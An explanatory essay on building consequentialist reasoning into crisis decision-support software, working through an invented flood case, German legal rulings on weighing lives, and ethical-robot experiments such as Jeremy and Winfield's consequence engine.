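# Consequentialist reasoning in software for crisis decisions

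## What it means to put consequentialist reasoning into crisis software

Consequentialism is the view in moral philosophy that whether an act is right depends only on how good its outcomes are compared with those of the alternatives. Utilitarianism is the form that judges outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, counted equally. Some emergency software works similarly, predicting how each available response would affect people and ranking the responses by those effects. Its users must decide whom to treat first, whether to evacuate a town, or which district to protect.

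Most such programs are decision-support systems, meaning software that gathers information, predicts the results of options or ranks those options for a person who decides. Kebair (2014), in *Towards a Multiagent Decision Support System for crisis Management*, described a system that would recognise that something abnormal is happening, work out what may follow, and plan the intervention that fits best. To forecast, the program would compare the present situation with stored past scenarios, on the assumption that similar situations tend to end in similar ways. Kebair tested only the first stage, which builds a picture of the current situation, on fires in a simulated city after an earthquake.

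A crisis is a severe threat to people or basic functions that requires a decision before anyone can resolve the uncertainty. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review that European scientists prepared for the European Commission, distinguishes a crisis from an emergency, which is just as urgent but recurs often enough for professionals to prepare. This difference matters for Kebair's analogy because a fire brigade can learn from a long record of house fires, while nobody had a comparable record to draw on in the first months of Covid-19.

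### The flood case

The calculations from here on use one invented case. A river is about to flood a town. A care home with 50 residents and a low-lying district with 40 people are in the water's path, and all 90 will die if nobody acts. Ten more people live on a farm that the flood will not reach. Crews have time for one action.

| Option | What the crews do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| H | Evacuate the care home | The 50 residents live; the 40 people in the district die |
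| S | Evacuate the low district | The 40 people in the district live; the 50 residents die |
| L | Reinforce the levee | With probability 0.6 all 90 live; otherwise all 90 die |
| D | Divert the water | All 90 live; the 10 people on the farm, who were safe, die |

Remaining life expectancy is 5 years for a care-home resident, 50 for a district resident and 40 for a person on the farm. The case is deliberately simpler than any real flood. It has a closed list of options, exact head counts and a single firm probability, so two people who rank the options differently must disagree about values, because the facts are given.

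### Software that predicts, ranks or acts

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the functions a machine can take over from people into four: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and executing it. Suppose the town buys three programs. The first reads the river gauges and computes that a reinforced levee would hold with probability 0.6. It covers acquisition and analysis, but the mayor still has to compare the four options. The second takes the same forecast and ranks H, S, L and D from best to worst, which is much of the work of choosing. The third covers all four functions. It controls the diversion gate and opens it when the river passes a height that an engineer entered months earlier, so that setting can determine whether the people on the farm live or die.

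The second program is the hardest to classify. A person still formally makes the decision, but Parasuraman and colleagues stressed that automation changes what people do as well as reducing their work. A mayor given a ranked list instead of a map has to approve or overrule a recommendation while the water rises. People also tend to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it, which is known as automation bias. If the mayor always takes the top option, the town has in practice delegated the decision to the software, even if its official procedures leave that decision to the mayor.

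### The parts of the program

For software to print that list, someone has to write the reasoning in a form a computer can run. In *Towards the Ethical Robot*, Gips specified what a robot needs to reason by consequences: a description of the situation, a way to generate possible actions, a way to predict the situation each would produce, and a way to evaluate how good that situation is. Gips placed the "ethical" component in the last of these, the evaluation function. That seems too narrow for crisis software, because the evaluation involves several decisions and the steps before it also involve moral choices.

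A common way to write the calculation is:

score(*a*) = Σₛ p(*s* | *a*) × Σᵢ *w*ᵢ × *u*ᵢ(*s*)

Here *a* is an option, *s* is a possible outcome, and p(*s* | *a*) is the probability of that outcome if the crews take that option. The term *u*ᵢ(*s*) measures how well person *i* fares in outcome *s*, and *w*ᵢ is that person's weight in the sum. The program uses this formula, called its objective function, to score every option on its list, then removes any option that a constraint forbids and ranks the rest.

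The list of options comes first, and the software can score only the actions on it. If the town's engineers leave out D, the question of the farm never comes up. If the crews could split up and evacuate half of each group, a list of four options leaves that out too.

Forecasting requires more than technical work, because someone has to decide what to forecast. SAPEA gives the example of a satellite image that shows how far a flood extends but not how many people it has trapped without safe drinking water. A program that works from the image alone will end up protecting land rather than people. The choice of method also matters. The same review describes how Savelberg and colleagues assessed the social vulnerability of Burkina Faso's communes in two ways from the same datasets, using an index based on theory and a statistical technique that derives its weights from the data. Many communes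 that ranked as most vulnerable under one method ranked as least vulnerable under the other, so an agency that sends aid to the most vulnerable communes would help different people depending on the method it used.

The welfare measure is the unit of *u*, which can be lives, life-years, or years of life weighted by wellbeing. In the flood case, the choice of unit determines whether it matters that the care-home residents have 5 years left to live and the people in the district have 50.

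The weights *w* and the choice of who gets an *i* determine how the software adds welfare across people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* divides classic utilitarianism into eleven claims, several of which correspond to settings in the program. The universal claim includes everyone affected in the sum, even people downstream who are omitted from the town's own model. Equal consideration gives every person the same weight, whereas a designer who wanted to favour the worst off would give them more. The total view adds up everyone's welfare, though a rival view uses the average per person.

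Another of the eleven claims is that an act's rightness depends on its actual consequences, regardless of what anyone foresaw. A program can't apply this standard when deciding, because the actual consequences come later. It has to use forecasts and a rule for handling uncertainty. The formula above uses expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. That rule is also a choice. L puts 90 lives at risk, and a town might reasonably want a rule that guards against the worst case.

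A constraint such as "never kill people who were safe" removes D before any scores are calculated. A strict consequentialist (Vojin Rakić, for one, defends consequentialism for disasters) could accept such a rule only for its effects, perhaps because people cooperate with authorities who follow it. The software could instead count the killing itself as a bad part of the outcome, which lowers D's score but keeps it on the list.

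Most pairs of the eleven claims are logically independent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, so a designer can adopt some without the others. A program can therefore be consequentialist in form but far from utilitarian. The encyclopedia's extreme example is a theory on which an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas. This is absurd, but it does judge acts only by their consequences. Dispatch software that minimises average response time is a more sensible example, since it ranks options by a single outcome, the average number of minutes a response takes.

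A program can use consequentialist reasoning even if nobody involved has used the word "consequentialism." Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015) describes an "Asimovian" robot, a label that recalls Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots. Its builders learned that it implemented consequentialist ethics from the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, who read their paper and concluded that the robot was ethical in a limited sense. The label alone would have suggested a different theory, because Asimov's laws read like a list of duties.

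In crisis management the unnamed value is often efficiency. Lee, Comes and colleagues (2026), in *Roadmap Toward Responsible AI in Crisis Resilience and Management*, argue that current models maximise efficiency and effectiveness for crisis managers and their organisations but don't formally represent fairness, which should guide the same decisions. They drew on a literature review and on focus groups with 13 practitioners in June 2021, so the evidence from practitioners is limited and dated, but their Covid-19 example is a good one. Governments relied on epidemiological models that predicted infections and the strain on the health system. Meanwhile, the poorest households suffered the highest income losses, and school closures hit disadvantaged children hardest. Leaving schooling out of the objective function gave it a weight of zero, without any modeller having to judge it worthless, at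 least until a minister considered it separately.

### What a crisis does to the calculation

Comes (2024), in *AI for crisis decisions*, treats urban crises as "super-wicked" problems. Planning theorists call a problem "wicked" if its definition only becomes clear through attempts to solve it. In 2012 Levin and colleagues added four markers of super-wicked problems, restated in *Position* (2026), an argument for planet-centred AI: time is short, the people seeking a solution also help cause the problem, no central body has much power to impose a solution, and everyone delays acting because they give the future too little weight. Comes uses the term more loosely, for any combination of great complexity and urgency. A flooding town clearly meets the first marker but may meet none of the others, so an argument about crisis software should not rely heavily on the label.

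Her account of time is more useful. In ordinary planning, people take longer over decisions with far-reaching effects. In a crisis, they must make equally far-reaching decisions in less time. Governments brought in lockdowns and travel bans very quickly during the pandemic, and switched from Russian gas to coal at similar speed after the invasion of Ukraine, despite the effect on their climate targets. Early in a crisis, people face an exceptional number of such decisions at once. The data are missing, contradictory or biased, and nobody has time to collect better data. Guidelines for human-centred AI recommend small, reversible steps as a standard safeguard, but many crisis actions are irreversible, and some, such as diverting a river, cannot be tried on a small scale first.

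These conditions impair both the software and the people who would otherwise decide. Poor data make the forecasts less reliable, haste shortens the list of options, and objectives that shift during the response can leave the objective function out of date within days. Comes reports that overloaded decision-makers concentrate on local actions with immediate effects and tend to overlook long-term and distributive effects, which is a good reason to have software track them. She also cites an experimental finding by Persson and Tinghög that time pressure moves people towards egalitarian solutions and away from efficient ones. Weights that designers fixed in calm conditions before the crisis will not shift in this way. Whether this is an advantage depends on whether one trusts people's preferences more when they are calm or when they are under time pressure.

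### Where such software is in use

Every application in Comes's 2024 survey automated the analysis of information, and many also automated its collection from satellites, drones, ground sensors and social media. Fewer automated choice and execution, and she found two different motives for doing so. The first is speed, because an earthquake arrives only seconds after it is detected, and a breaking levee or flash flood also requires an extremely fast response. The second is distrust of politics. Forecast-based financing ties the release of aid money to a forecast, and automated assessments of food insecurity can feed into a declaration of famine. Supporters want these decisions to be transparent and repeatable, and not influenced by officials' own motives. Comes responds that the power then moves to whoever selects the data and sets the thresholds.

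A SAPEA working group chaired by Comes published a more recent review in December 2025. It reported that AI weather models have outperformed the best numerical models on global forecasts, including tropical cyclone tracks. Computer vision turns satellite and drone images into damage assessments in near real time, though civil protection services still mostly look at the raw drone footage. Other tools help handle emergency calls. Large language models increasingly serve as a "co-pilot" in crisis communication and resource allocation, but the working group found little published research on that use. It considers agentic AI for decision support experimental; such systems can make decisions autonomously.

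Software is well established for predicting crises, then, but much less so for choosing a response. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025) similarly reports that people rarely use AI openly to make decisions in crises that spread across connected systems, because unreliable information and difficult moral choices make AI hard to trust. It adds that forecasting models do guide early containment and the allocation of resources in pandemics. A technical report from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, ITU (2026), lists decision-support systems as one of six categories, alongside alerts, forecasts, hazard maps, dashboards and chatbots.

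It is harder to establish how often software already ranks people or places for help. SAPEA deliberately left out an inventory of products because it would have dated quickly. PreventionWeb's *Artificial intelligence in emergency and crisis management*, a summary of the European advice, notes that the EU still lacks a comprehensive assessment of the risks of crisis AI, and lists a formal assessment and an inventory among the recommendations. The EU's AI Act classes systems as high-risk if they set priorities in dispatching emergency services or perform triage, the ordering of patients when staff cannot treat them all at once. This category excludes general early-warning and risk-prediction tools unless they directly affect dispatch.

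SAPEA goes further than the law and advises against referring morally challenging decisions and trade-offs to an AI tool. Yet its list of useful applications includes optimisation tools that balance several objectives, and the siting of relief hubs. These positions are hard to reconcile, because an optimiser for relief hubs trades quicker help for one village against slower help for another, using weights that a person set.

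## Deciding whether outcomes alone should settle the matter

If the flood program counts only deaths, it ranks D first. Diverting the water (D) kills the 10 people on the farm. Reinforcing the levee (L) leaves a 0.4 chance that all 90 people in the water's path die, or 36 expected deaths. H leads to 40 deaths and S to 50. D would still rank first if the levee's chance of holding were somewhat better than the forecast of 0.6, since it would have to be about 0.89 for L to match D.

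Many people would still refuse to open the diversion gate, because the people on the farm are safe unless the crews open it. A designer has to either accept this objection and base the program's decisions on more than the count, or argue that the count is enough in an emergency.

### The argument for consequentialism in disasters

The philosopher Vojin Rakić makes such an argument with an invented bombing. Terrorists blow up the main hall of an airport, killing a few dozen people and wounding hundreds. Some of the wounded will almost certainly die, some have moderate or good chances if they get treatment, and others are in no danger. There are too few medical staff for everyone. Rakić holds that they should treat severely injured people with a reasonable chance of living, because effort spent on near-hopeless cases would leave fewer survivors. His route from there to a moral theory runs roughly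 like this:

1. In a disaster many lives are at stake, and rescuers lack the means to save them all.
2. Saving lives is a universal value, so it outranks conventions that hold only in particular cultures.
3. Treating lives equally is also more than a convention, but it can give way when equal treatment would mean fewer survivors.
4. Rescuers may therefore pass over a patient who is unlikely to live, and may even have a duty to do so.
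5. Consequentialism gives the right answer here, so it is the better theory for disasters.

Rakić uses amputations to support the second step. Disaster responders keep performing them because they save lives, even though some communities have cast out amputees and left them to starve. This is an odd example for a consequentialist, who should count the starvation too. A program that tracked patients only until they left the hospital would record a success for one who later starved.

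Rakić also limits his argument to crises. In one example, David needs a new heart, Klaas a liver and Hakan a pancreas. Nemanja is healthy, and his wife tells him he has a moral duty to die and supply all three organs. Rakić finds this absurd. He argues that consequentialism is the wrong theory in ordinary settings, where a doctor's duty is to give the best possible care to the patient in front of them. Crises differ from ordinary settings, he says, mainly in the number of people affected.

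### Numbers, scarcity and public office

The number of lives at stake can't alone explain the difference between the two cases. If the organ case were a hundred times larger, with 300 patients needing organs and 100 healthy people who could supply them, hundreds of lives would depend on the decision, as at the airport, but hardly anyone would conclude that surgeons may kill the healthy people. If the bombing case were reduced to one doctor with two patients and one ventilator, giving the ventilator to the patient who is more likely to live would seem as reasonable as the same kind of choice did in the airport hall.

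Rakić's fuller description of a disaster also includes a shortage of the resources needed to save people. This explains why triage has no place in a well-supplied hospital, but it doesn't explain the organ case, because David, Klaas and Hakan are dying from a shortage of organs.

Whom someone may help first depends partly on whether they hold a public role. In an emergency at an airport, a passer-by may run to her own brother first, but a medic on duty may not, because the medic distributes help on everyone's behalf. Lee, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system*, describe a project to build a drone that finds wounded soldiers and sends their vital signs to a medic. They leave the next step to the medic, whom they expect to make a consequentialist judgement about what will happen to the casualties and where care should go first. The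 medic also has duties that don't depend on outcomes.

The mayor's office gives her authority over the town's crews and pumps, and none of the 90 people in danger has a prior claim to a particular truck. But her office gives her no similar authority over the lives of the people on the farm. Rakić's cases seem to differ in the same way. The airport medics share out help that is theirs to give, while Nemanja's wife proposes to take something that belongs to him. On this reading, H, S and L are triage decisions, and D is closer to the organ case.

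If that is right, the fifth step fails. Someone who believes in strong individual rights can accept the airport triage without becoming a consequentialist, because the patient the medics pass over had no right to be treated ahead of the others. But in Rakić's other disaster example, a retreating army has to leave some of its wounded behind, and he thinks it may give preference to medical staff because they can go on to save others. This ranks people by their usefulness, which a believer in equal rights might well resist.

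A consequentialist can reasonably reply that the 90 people in the town have as much to lose as the 10 on the farm, and that it makes no difference to them whether they would die from an act or an omission. Protecting the farm raises the expected death toll from 10 to 36, and somebody has to justify the 26 extra expected deaths to the people who bear the risk.

### Rights, thresholds and the power to declare an emergency

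One reason not to decide by outcomes alone is that rights hold in emergencies too. Schuster (2023), in *Coping with Moral Dilemmas in German Criminal Law Theory and Justice*, gives three reasons why German law forbids killing a few people to save many. Every human life has equal rank and cannot be quantified. Killing someone is worse than failing to save someone, however many people the killing would rescue. And a person who is already safe has a stronger legal position than one who has only a chance of rescue.

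The three reasons differ in strength. If nobody could count lives, the mayor would have no reason to send her only crew to 50 people rather than to one. The other two reasons apply directly to D and still let her count lives when she distributes help. Schuster calls the position almost logically compelling, since otherwise the state could force a healthy person to give up their organs for five patients. A consequentialist can answer that such a policy would do more harm than good because it would make people afraid of hospitals. That may be correct, but it makes Nemanja's safety depend on how other people would react to his death.

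An absolute prohibition is hardest to defend when the numbers are extreme, such as 10 people on the farm and a million in the city. Some philosophers therefore hold that rights must be respected unless enough lives are at stake, a position known as threshold deontology. This matches what many people believe about both small and extreme numbers. Its defenders have more trouble saying where the threshold lies, or why one more person in danger should make a forbidden killing permissible.

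Another worry is who decides that there is an emergency. Rakić accepts that the absolute ruler of a small, threatened state could use immoral means to keep empires from overrunning it, but that ruler also judges how threatened the state is. Schuster gives a real example of the danger. German courts tried psychiatric doctors for helping the Nazi state murder mentally ill patients in 1940 and 1941. The doctors claimed that they had handed over a few patients to prevent the killing of all the others, but in many cases the supposed dilemma turned out to be a lie.

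Consequentialists can share the worry that emergency powers will be abused, since abuse is a bad outcome, and they can ask that someone other than whoever uses the powers declare the emergency. In software, if a program has an emergency mode that switches off its constraints, the input that triggers that mode needs more protection than any other.

Two philosophers of emergency emphasize what governments should do beforehand. Tom Sorell argues that preventing public emergencies is an urgent task for states because emergencies seem to loosen moral inhibitions. Naomi Zack holds that ordinary moral principles still apply in disasters and that governments owe people preparation, so that fewer such choices arise. Neither argument helps the mayor tonight, but both are reasons to ask why her town has only one crew.

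### Three ways to encode a limit

A designer who wants to protect the farm can use a filter, a weight or a threshold. All three give the same result for the town as described, but their results differ if the town grows.

| Encoding | 90 people in danger, 10 on the farm | 900 people in danger, 10 on the farm |
|---|---|---|
| Filter: remove any option that kills people who were safe | L wins with 36 expected deaths | L wins with 360 expected deaths |
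| Weight: count each person killed as 5 deaths | L wins, 36 against 50 for D | D wins, 50 against 360 for L |
| Threshold: lift the filter once 500 people are in danger | L wins, because the filter still applies | D wins, 10 deaths against 360 for L |

Whoever writes a filter accepts that no number of people in the town could justify the diversion, which in the larger town means accepting 360 expected deaths to spare 10 people. They must also define killing. If a reinforced levee pushed enough water across the river to drown someone there, the filter might have to remove L too. If the diversion had only a 1 per cent chance of reaching the farm, a filter against any risk of killing would still remove it, along with much of what emergency services do, such as driving ambulances fast through traffic. In practice the filter needs a probability below which it doesn't apply, and the prohibition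 is then not quite absolute.

Suppose the author instead chooses a weight, *k*, which is the number of ordinary deaths that count as much as one killing. D then scores 10*k*, which is worse than L's 36 only if *k* is above 3.6. The same weight between killing people and letting them die also applies to towns that the author never considered. With *k* = 5 and the same levee odds, D scores better than L once 126 people are in danger, because L then scores 50.4, its expected deaths, and D scores 50.

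The weight also makes the farm's safety depend on the levee forecast. With *k* = 3.8, D scores 38 and L wins with 36. If a new gauge reading lowers the chance that the levee holds from 0.6 to 0.55, L rises to 40.5 and H is 40, so D wins with 38. The farm's residents then lose their protection even though nothing at the farm has changed.

A threshold works as a filter until the number of people in danger reaches a chosen level, and then it stops applying. With 499 people in danger, the program recommends L, at about 200 expected deaths. With 500, it recommends D, and the 10 people on the farm die. The author has to defend that jump and define who counts as being in danger, because an official who wants the diversion could reach 500 by drawing a larger flood zone. A fixed threshold also ignores how many people the option kills. With 500 people in danger, it would let the program flood a farm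 with 199 residents, since L would lead to 200 expected deaths. The author could instead require 50 people in danger for each person killed, which gives the same answer for this farm and better protects a farm with more residents.

A filter fits the view that rights are absolute, and a threshold fits the view that they can be overridden when enough is at stake. A weight fits the view that killing is a worse kind of outcome but still an outcome. The weight is also the easiest to add to an existing objective function, but that is a poor reason to choose it.

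### Programs that separate intended from foreseen harm

All three encodings treat every killing alike. An older tradition in ethics, the doctrine of double effect, distinguishes harm that someone intends from harm that they only foresee. It permits an act with both a good and a bad effect if it meets four conditions: the act is not wrong in itself, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, the agent intends only the good effect, and the good is at least as great as the bad.

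Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, turned these conditions into rules for a computer. They used answer set programming, in which a programmer writes a problem as logical rules and a solver finds the sets of facts that satisfy them. They tested the rules on the trolley problem, in which a train is about to kill five workers. The agent can switch the train to a side track, where it will kill one person, or push an onlooker from a bridge into its path, which will kill the onlooker and stop the train.

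Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya had already modelled this dilemma in logic, but their program labelled each killing as intentional or unintentional from the start. Berreby and colleagues objected that this meant the programmer had answered the moral question in advance and would need to write a new program for every case. They wanted the solver to derive the answer from causes, so their program describes the world without moral terms, as a chain of events with preconditions and effects. A separate layer of rules marks an event as undesirable if it violates someone's right, such as the right to stay alive. An action is impermissible if it causes an undesirable event that then brings about the good result or prevents a different harm.

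In the bridge case, hitting the onlooker stops the train before it reaches the five workers, so the solver rejects the push. In the switch case, the train has left the main track before it hits anyone, so the death on the side track contributes nothing to the rescue. The solver permits the switch, which matches what most people say in studies. If there are five people on the side track and one on the main track, the fourth condition forbids the switch.

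The method is less dependable in the farm case than the trolley results suggest. Suppose the programmer writes that opening the gate turns the river away from the town, and that the water then reaches the farm. D has the same structure as the switch case, so the rules permit it. Suppose instead that the programmer writes a single event in which water spreads over the farm, drowning the residents and lowering the river. An undesirable event now prevents the flooding of the town, as in the bridge case, so the rules forbid D. Both descriptions fit the same flood. Berreby and colleagues hoped to move moral reasoning from the programmer to the program, but the programmer still does much of it here when choosing how to divide up events. The published rules also contain no probabilities, so they couldn't represent L, the option that wins under all three encodings in the original town.

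### Legal limits on weighing lives

German law is stricter than double effect. Schuster describes a case that the jurist Hans Welzel devised in 1951, in which a railway switchman diverts a freight train away from a full passenger train and into a group of track workers. The workers' deaths are a side effect, yet the switchman acts unlawfully. D has the same structure. He may still escape punishment, since most German scholars would excuse someone who sacrificed a few to save many in such a case, although the conditions for the excuse are largely unclear. In US criminal law, by contrast, Schuster notes that weighing lives does not appear to be ruled out from the start.

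The leading constitutional case concerns a provision of Germany's Aviation Security Act that allowed the air force to shoot down a plane hijackers meant to use as a weapon. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down the provision in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, holding that the state would treat innocent passengers as "mere objects" by killing them to save others. The judges rejected the argument that the passengers were doomed anyway, because a person's dignity does not depend on how long they have left to live. They also doubted that anyone could know the passengers were doomed. A pilots' association had told them that interceptor crews can see little of what happens on board, and a cabin crew union had said that the situation can change within seconds while messages pass through error-prone channels.

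The case for sparing the farm is stronger than the case for sparing the passengers, since the people on the farm can expect 40 more years of life. The judges did not decide whether people might have to sacrifice their lives to defend the state itself from destruction, and they left it to criminal law to deal with someone who gave the order regardless. They found that force against a plane carrying only attackers would have been compatible with the right to life, but they struck down that part of the provision too because the federal government lacked the power to legislate on the matter, according to the court's press release, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006).

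For a software designer, the most useful point in the judgment is its distinction between authorising a killing in advance and excusing one afterwards. A court may take into account the terrible pressure on a pilot or a switchman, but an engineer who writes a rule permitting D does so months before any flood, without that pressure. The engineer's position is closer to that of the legislators, whom the court forbade to declare such killings lawful in advance. The ruling concerned a statute, so extending it to a public authority's software is an inference, though a fairly natural one.

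Triage raises a different legal question because no doctor can treat two patients with one ventilator. Schuster treats this as a conflict between duties to act, in which a doctor who can fulfil only one duty isn't at fault for not fulfilling the other. In 2020, people with severe disabilities complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that German law would not protect them if intensive care ran short during the pandemic. The court agreed in December 2021, according to its summary of the order, *The legislator must take effective measures* (2021). It held that human dignity rules out weighing one life against another, but that the legislator may set criteria for allocating scarce treatment. These may include a patient's likelihood of surviving the acute illness but not their life expectancy beyond it.

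Outcomes therefore still count, in one narrow form. In their order, the judges also warned that doctors might treat disability as a sign of poor prospects. The professional guidelines then in use explicitly prohibited doctors from ranking patients by disability, but listed frailty and other illnesses as such signs. Deleting a "disability" field from a triage program would not remove this risk if the program still used a frailty score.

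Parliament responded in December 2022 by passing section 5c of the Infection Protection Act. It based allocation on current and short-term chances of survival, and generally required two experienced doctors to agree. It also barred doctors from taking treatment away from one patient to give it to another. This rule is a filter of the kind described above, since it protects the patient who already has the ventilator even if a newcomer would be more likely to survive.

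According to the Deutscher Behindertenrat, the German disability council, 14 doctors challenged the statute together with the doctors' union Marburger Bund. In an order published in November 2025, the court declared section 5c void. The Library of Congress, in *Germany* (2025), explains that the rule restricted doctors' freedom to practise their profession and that the federal government had no power to enact it. Two of the eight judges dissented. The court did not examine whether the criteria were acceptable, so the order does not show that ranking patients by short-term survival is unlawful. The duty to protect disabled people remains, and the states may legislate. The Senat von Berlin (2025), the city-state's government, said that month in reply to a parliamentary question that it would work with the other states on a coordinated rule.

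### The flood case without option D

Real diversions are seldom as stark as D. On 2 May 2011 the US Army Corps of Engineers blew open a levee at Birds Point, Missouri, to lower the rivers threatening the town of Cairo, Illinois. The water covered about 130,000 acres, mostly farmland, after the authorities had moved out the roughly 200 people who lived there. The government had designated the land as a floodway in 1928 and had bought the right to flood most of it, so the owners had a weaker claim against flooding than the people on the invented farm. A filter against killing would have allowed this plan. The Corps still had to weigh homes and crops against the danger to a town, and that comparison belongs in the objective function.

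The mayor's crews have time for only one action and cannot clear the farm before they open the gate. In the rest of the flood case, a filter excludes D. The arguments above don't compel that choice, and a convinced consequentialist will object that it adds 26 expected deaths. But it limits the later calculations to options that distribute help, where counting outcomes is least disputed. The remaining options are L, with 36 expected deaths, H, with 40, and S, with 50.

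## Choosing between calculating on the spot and following rules set in advance

With D excluded, ranking L, H and S takes a few multiplications that the mayor could do on paper. In a real flood, she would have many more options, the forecasts would change by the hour, and the water might arrive before she had finished comparing. Critics have long raised this problem against consequentialism in general, arguing that the theory gives people no usable guidance because nobody can work out the consequences of an act in the time available for choosing it.

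### Judging acts and choosing them

Consequentialists usually distinguish a criterion of rightness, a standard for judging acts, from a decision procedure, a method for choosing them. A hospital can judge a protocol by how many patients recover and still want its nurses to follow it rather than estimate recovery rates at each bedside.

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, proposed that people measure pleasures and pains by features such as intensity and duration, but he did not expect them to do so "previously to every moral judgment." Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, quotes this passage to show that critics misunderstand the theory. In 1971 the philosopher R. Eugene Bales similarly argued that utilitarianism could correctly explain what makes acts right even if nobody could use it to decide how to act.

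Consequentialist software needs a procedure for choosing acts as well as a criterion for judging them. R. M. Hare, a British philosopher, offered one by dividing moral thinking into two levels. At the critical level, someone with full information and enough time works out which act has the best consequences. At the intuitive level, where people make nearly all their decisions, they follow rules that have generally led to good results. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, an essay on machines that care for patients, applies this to an imaginary program, HedonMed, which calculates whenever it can. If its clock shows that the calculation won't finish in time, it acts on a rule, keeps calculating, and drops the rule once it has the result.

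HedonMed leaves out part of what Hare wanted from rules. Gary Varner, whose reading of Hare the essay follows, notes that people who have properly absorbed a rule hesitate to break it even when their own reasoning clearly favours doing so. That hesitation is useful if the reasoning starts from a false belief. Suppose the flood program had a rule against opening the diversion gate but dropped the rule whenever it finished a calculation. If a river gauge were faulty, the calculation would not correct the error, and the people on the farm could die as a result.

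### Jeremy and the limits of arithmetic

If people calculate too slowly, a computer might simply do it for them. Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen put this idea into a program in 2005 and named it Jeremy, after Bentham. For each possible action, the user enters the number of people affected. For each person, the user then enters the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure on a scale such as 2 to −2, its duration in days, and its probability. Jeremy multiplies the three numbers, adds the results for everyone and recommends the action with the highest total:

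total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

Suppose a user gives every day of life an intensity of 1 and enters the life expectancies from the flood case. H scores 50 × 1,825 days, or 91,250. S scores 40 × 18,250, or 730,000, and L scores 0.6 times their sum, or 492,750. However fast the computer, Jeremy would recommend S, which leads to the most deaths of the three, because multiplying by duration makes the program count days of life instead of lives.

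The Andersons thought a machine could follow utilitarianism better than people do, because people tend to estimate instead of doing the sums, favour themselves and those close to them, and overlook some of the actions open to them. A program does do the sums. It also avoids favouritism to some extent, since it applies the same weights every time, but a person chose those weights and may have been biased. It is doubtful that a program would overlook fewer actions. It can prompt its user for alternatives, but the Andersons' program, Jeremy, compares only the actions that someone enters.

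Faster calculation doesn't make up for missing knowledge of effects either. Software can sometimes learn effects by trial and error, but this takes many errors. *The folly of trolleys* (Roff, 2018), an essay on self-driving cars, describes how researchers at Carnegie Mellon University taught an aerial robot to navigate by letting it crash more than 11,500 times. Software for flood response can't be trained on that many real floods, so it depends on simulations, which cover only the effects their developers thought to include.

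Calculating on the spot is also difficult because an action's outcome can depend on how other people act. Bench-Capon illustrates this with a scenario based on the fable of the ant and the grasshopper. In summer, each agent chooses to work, which builds up food, or to play, which is more pleasant. In winter, those who played must ask a worker for food, and they die if the worker refuses. If everyone plays, everyone dies. However quickly an agent computes, it can't score "play" without predicting what the others will do. Evacuation software has the same problem when it directs every driver to the emptiest road.

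### A robot that simulates before it moves

Jeremy's user had to supply the forecasts. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built a small wheeled robot with a "consequence engine", a simulator that produces forecasts while the robot moves. A second robot stood in for a person and drove towards a virtual hole in the floor. Every half second, the system went through these steps:

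1. A tracking system passed the positions of the robots to the simulator.
2. The simulator ran about 30 possible movements of the rescue robot, looking 10 seconds ahead for each.
3. The program scored how dangerous each movement would be for the robot and for the "person". In the illustration that Winfield and colleagues give, 0 is safe, 4 is a slow collision and 10 is a fall into the hole.
4. If the person would be equally safe whatever the robot did, the program chose a movement that was safe for the robot. Otherwise it chose the one least dangerous to the person, even at some risk to the robot.

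With one person to protect, the robot succeeded every time by driving into the other robot's path and deflecting it. The researchers then added a second "person", as far from the hole as the first. In 33 runs, the robot saved at least one about 58 per cent of the time and both 9 per cent. It saved neither in 14 runs, according to Create Digital, an Australian engineering magazine.

In some failures, the rescue robot could easily have reached one of the two robots in danger. Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, explains that the program could change its choice every half second, so the robot "dithered" between them. Some successes were due to chance. The robots never started at exactly the same place and time, so the simulator sometimes detected danger to one first, and the rescue robot set off before the simulator detected danger to the other.

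The simulator was fast enough, and its forecasts were adequate for a single rescue, but nothing in the program made it stick to a choice. Flood crews would fare no better if they switched between heading for the care home and the low district after every gauge reading. A rule set in advance would prevent this. For example, it could allow crews already on their way to change course only if the new plan would save at least ten more people. The researchers could also have made each simulation include the robot's own later changes of plan, but the program would then have had to simulate sequences of decisions, which are far more numerous than single decisions.

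The conditions also made the robot's task easier. The tracking system showed it everything in the arena, and an external laptop ran the simulations. The simulator contained a fixed map, so the robot couldn't have responded to a new hole.

*An architecture for ethical robots (2016)* applied the approach to a humanoid robot. An "Ethical Layer" added to the robot's existing controls predicted the outcomes of possible actions and checked them against a set of rules. In four experiments, the robot kept a second humanoid, which stood in for a person, from harm. In another experiment, researchers made a helpful robot competitive or aggressive by changing one line of code, since a simulator can be used with any objective function. Winfield said in June 2025 that no ethical robots were in real-world use and that none seemed likely for some years.

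Winfield has also argued, on Robohub, that consequentialism is easier to build into a robot than duties or virtues because a simulator can estimate consequences. This seems right for a robot with 30 possible movements and one hole to avoid. But even if such a program is easy to build, the computation needed to run it can rise very steeply.

### Why exact calculation can take too long

A program that already has a forecast for each action can score single actions quickly, and doubling the number of actions roughly doubles the time. Choosing a combination of actions can take much longer, because the value of a plan may not equal the sum of the values of its parts. For example, sending buses to a care home and clearing the road to it each achieve little without the other. To be sure of finding the best plan, the program may have to check every combination.

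*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) counts the plans available to an agent that can perform each action at most once. If only the choice of actions matters, *n* actions give 2ⁿ − 1 plans. If their order matters too, the number grows roughly with the factorial of *n*.

| Actions available | Plans if order doesn't matter | Plans if order matters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 |
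| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 billion billion |

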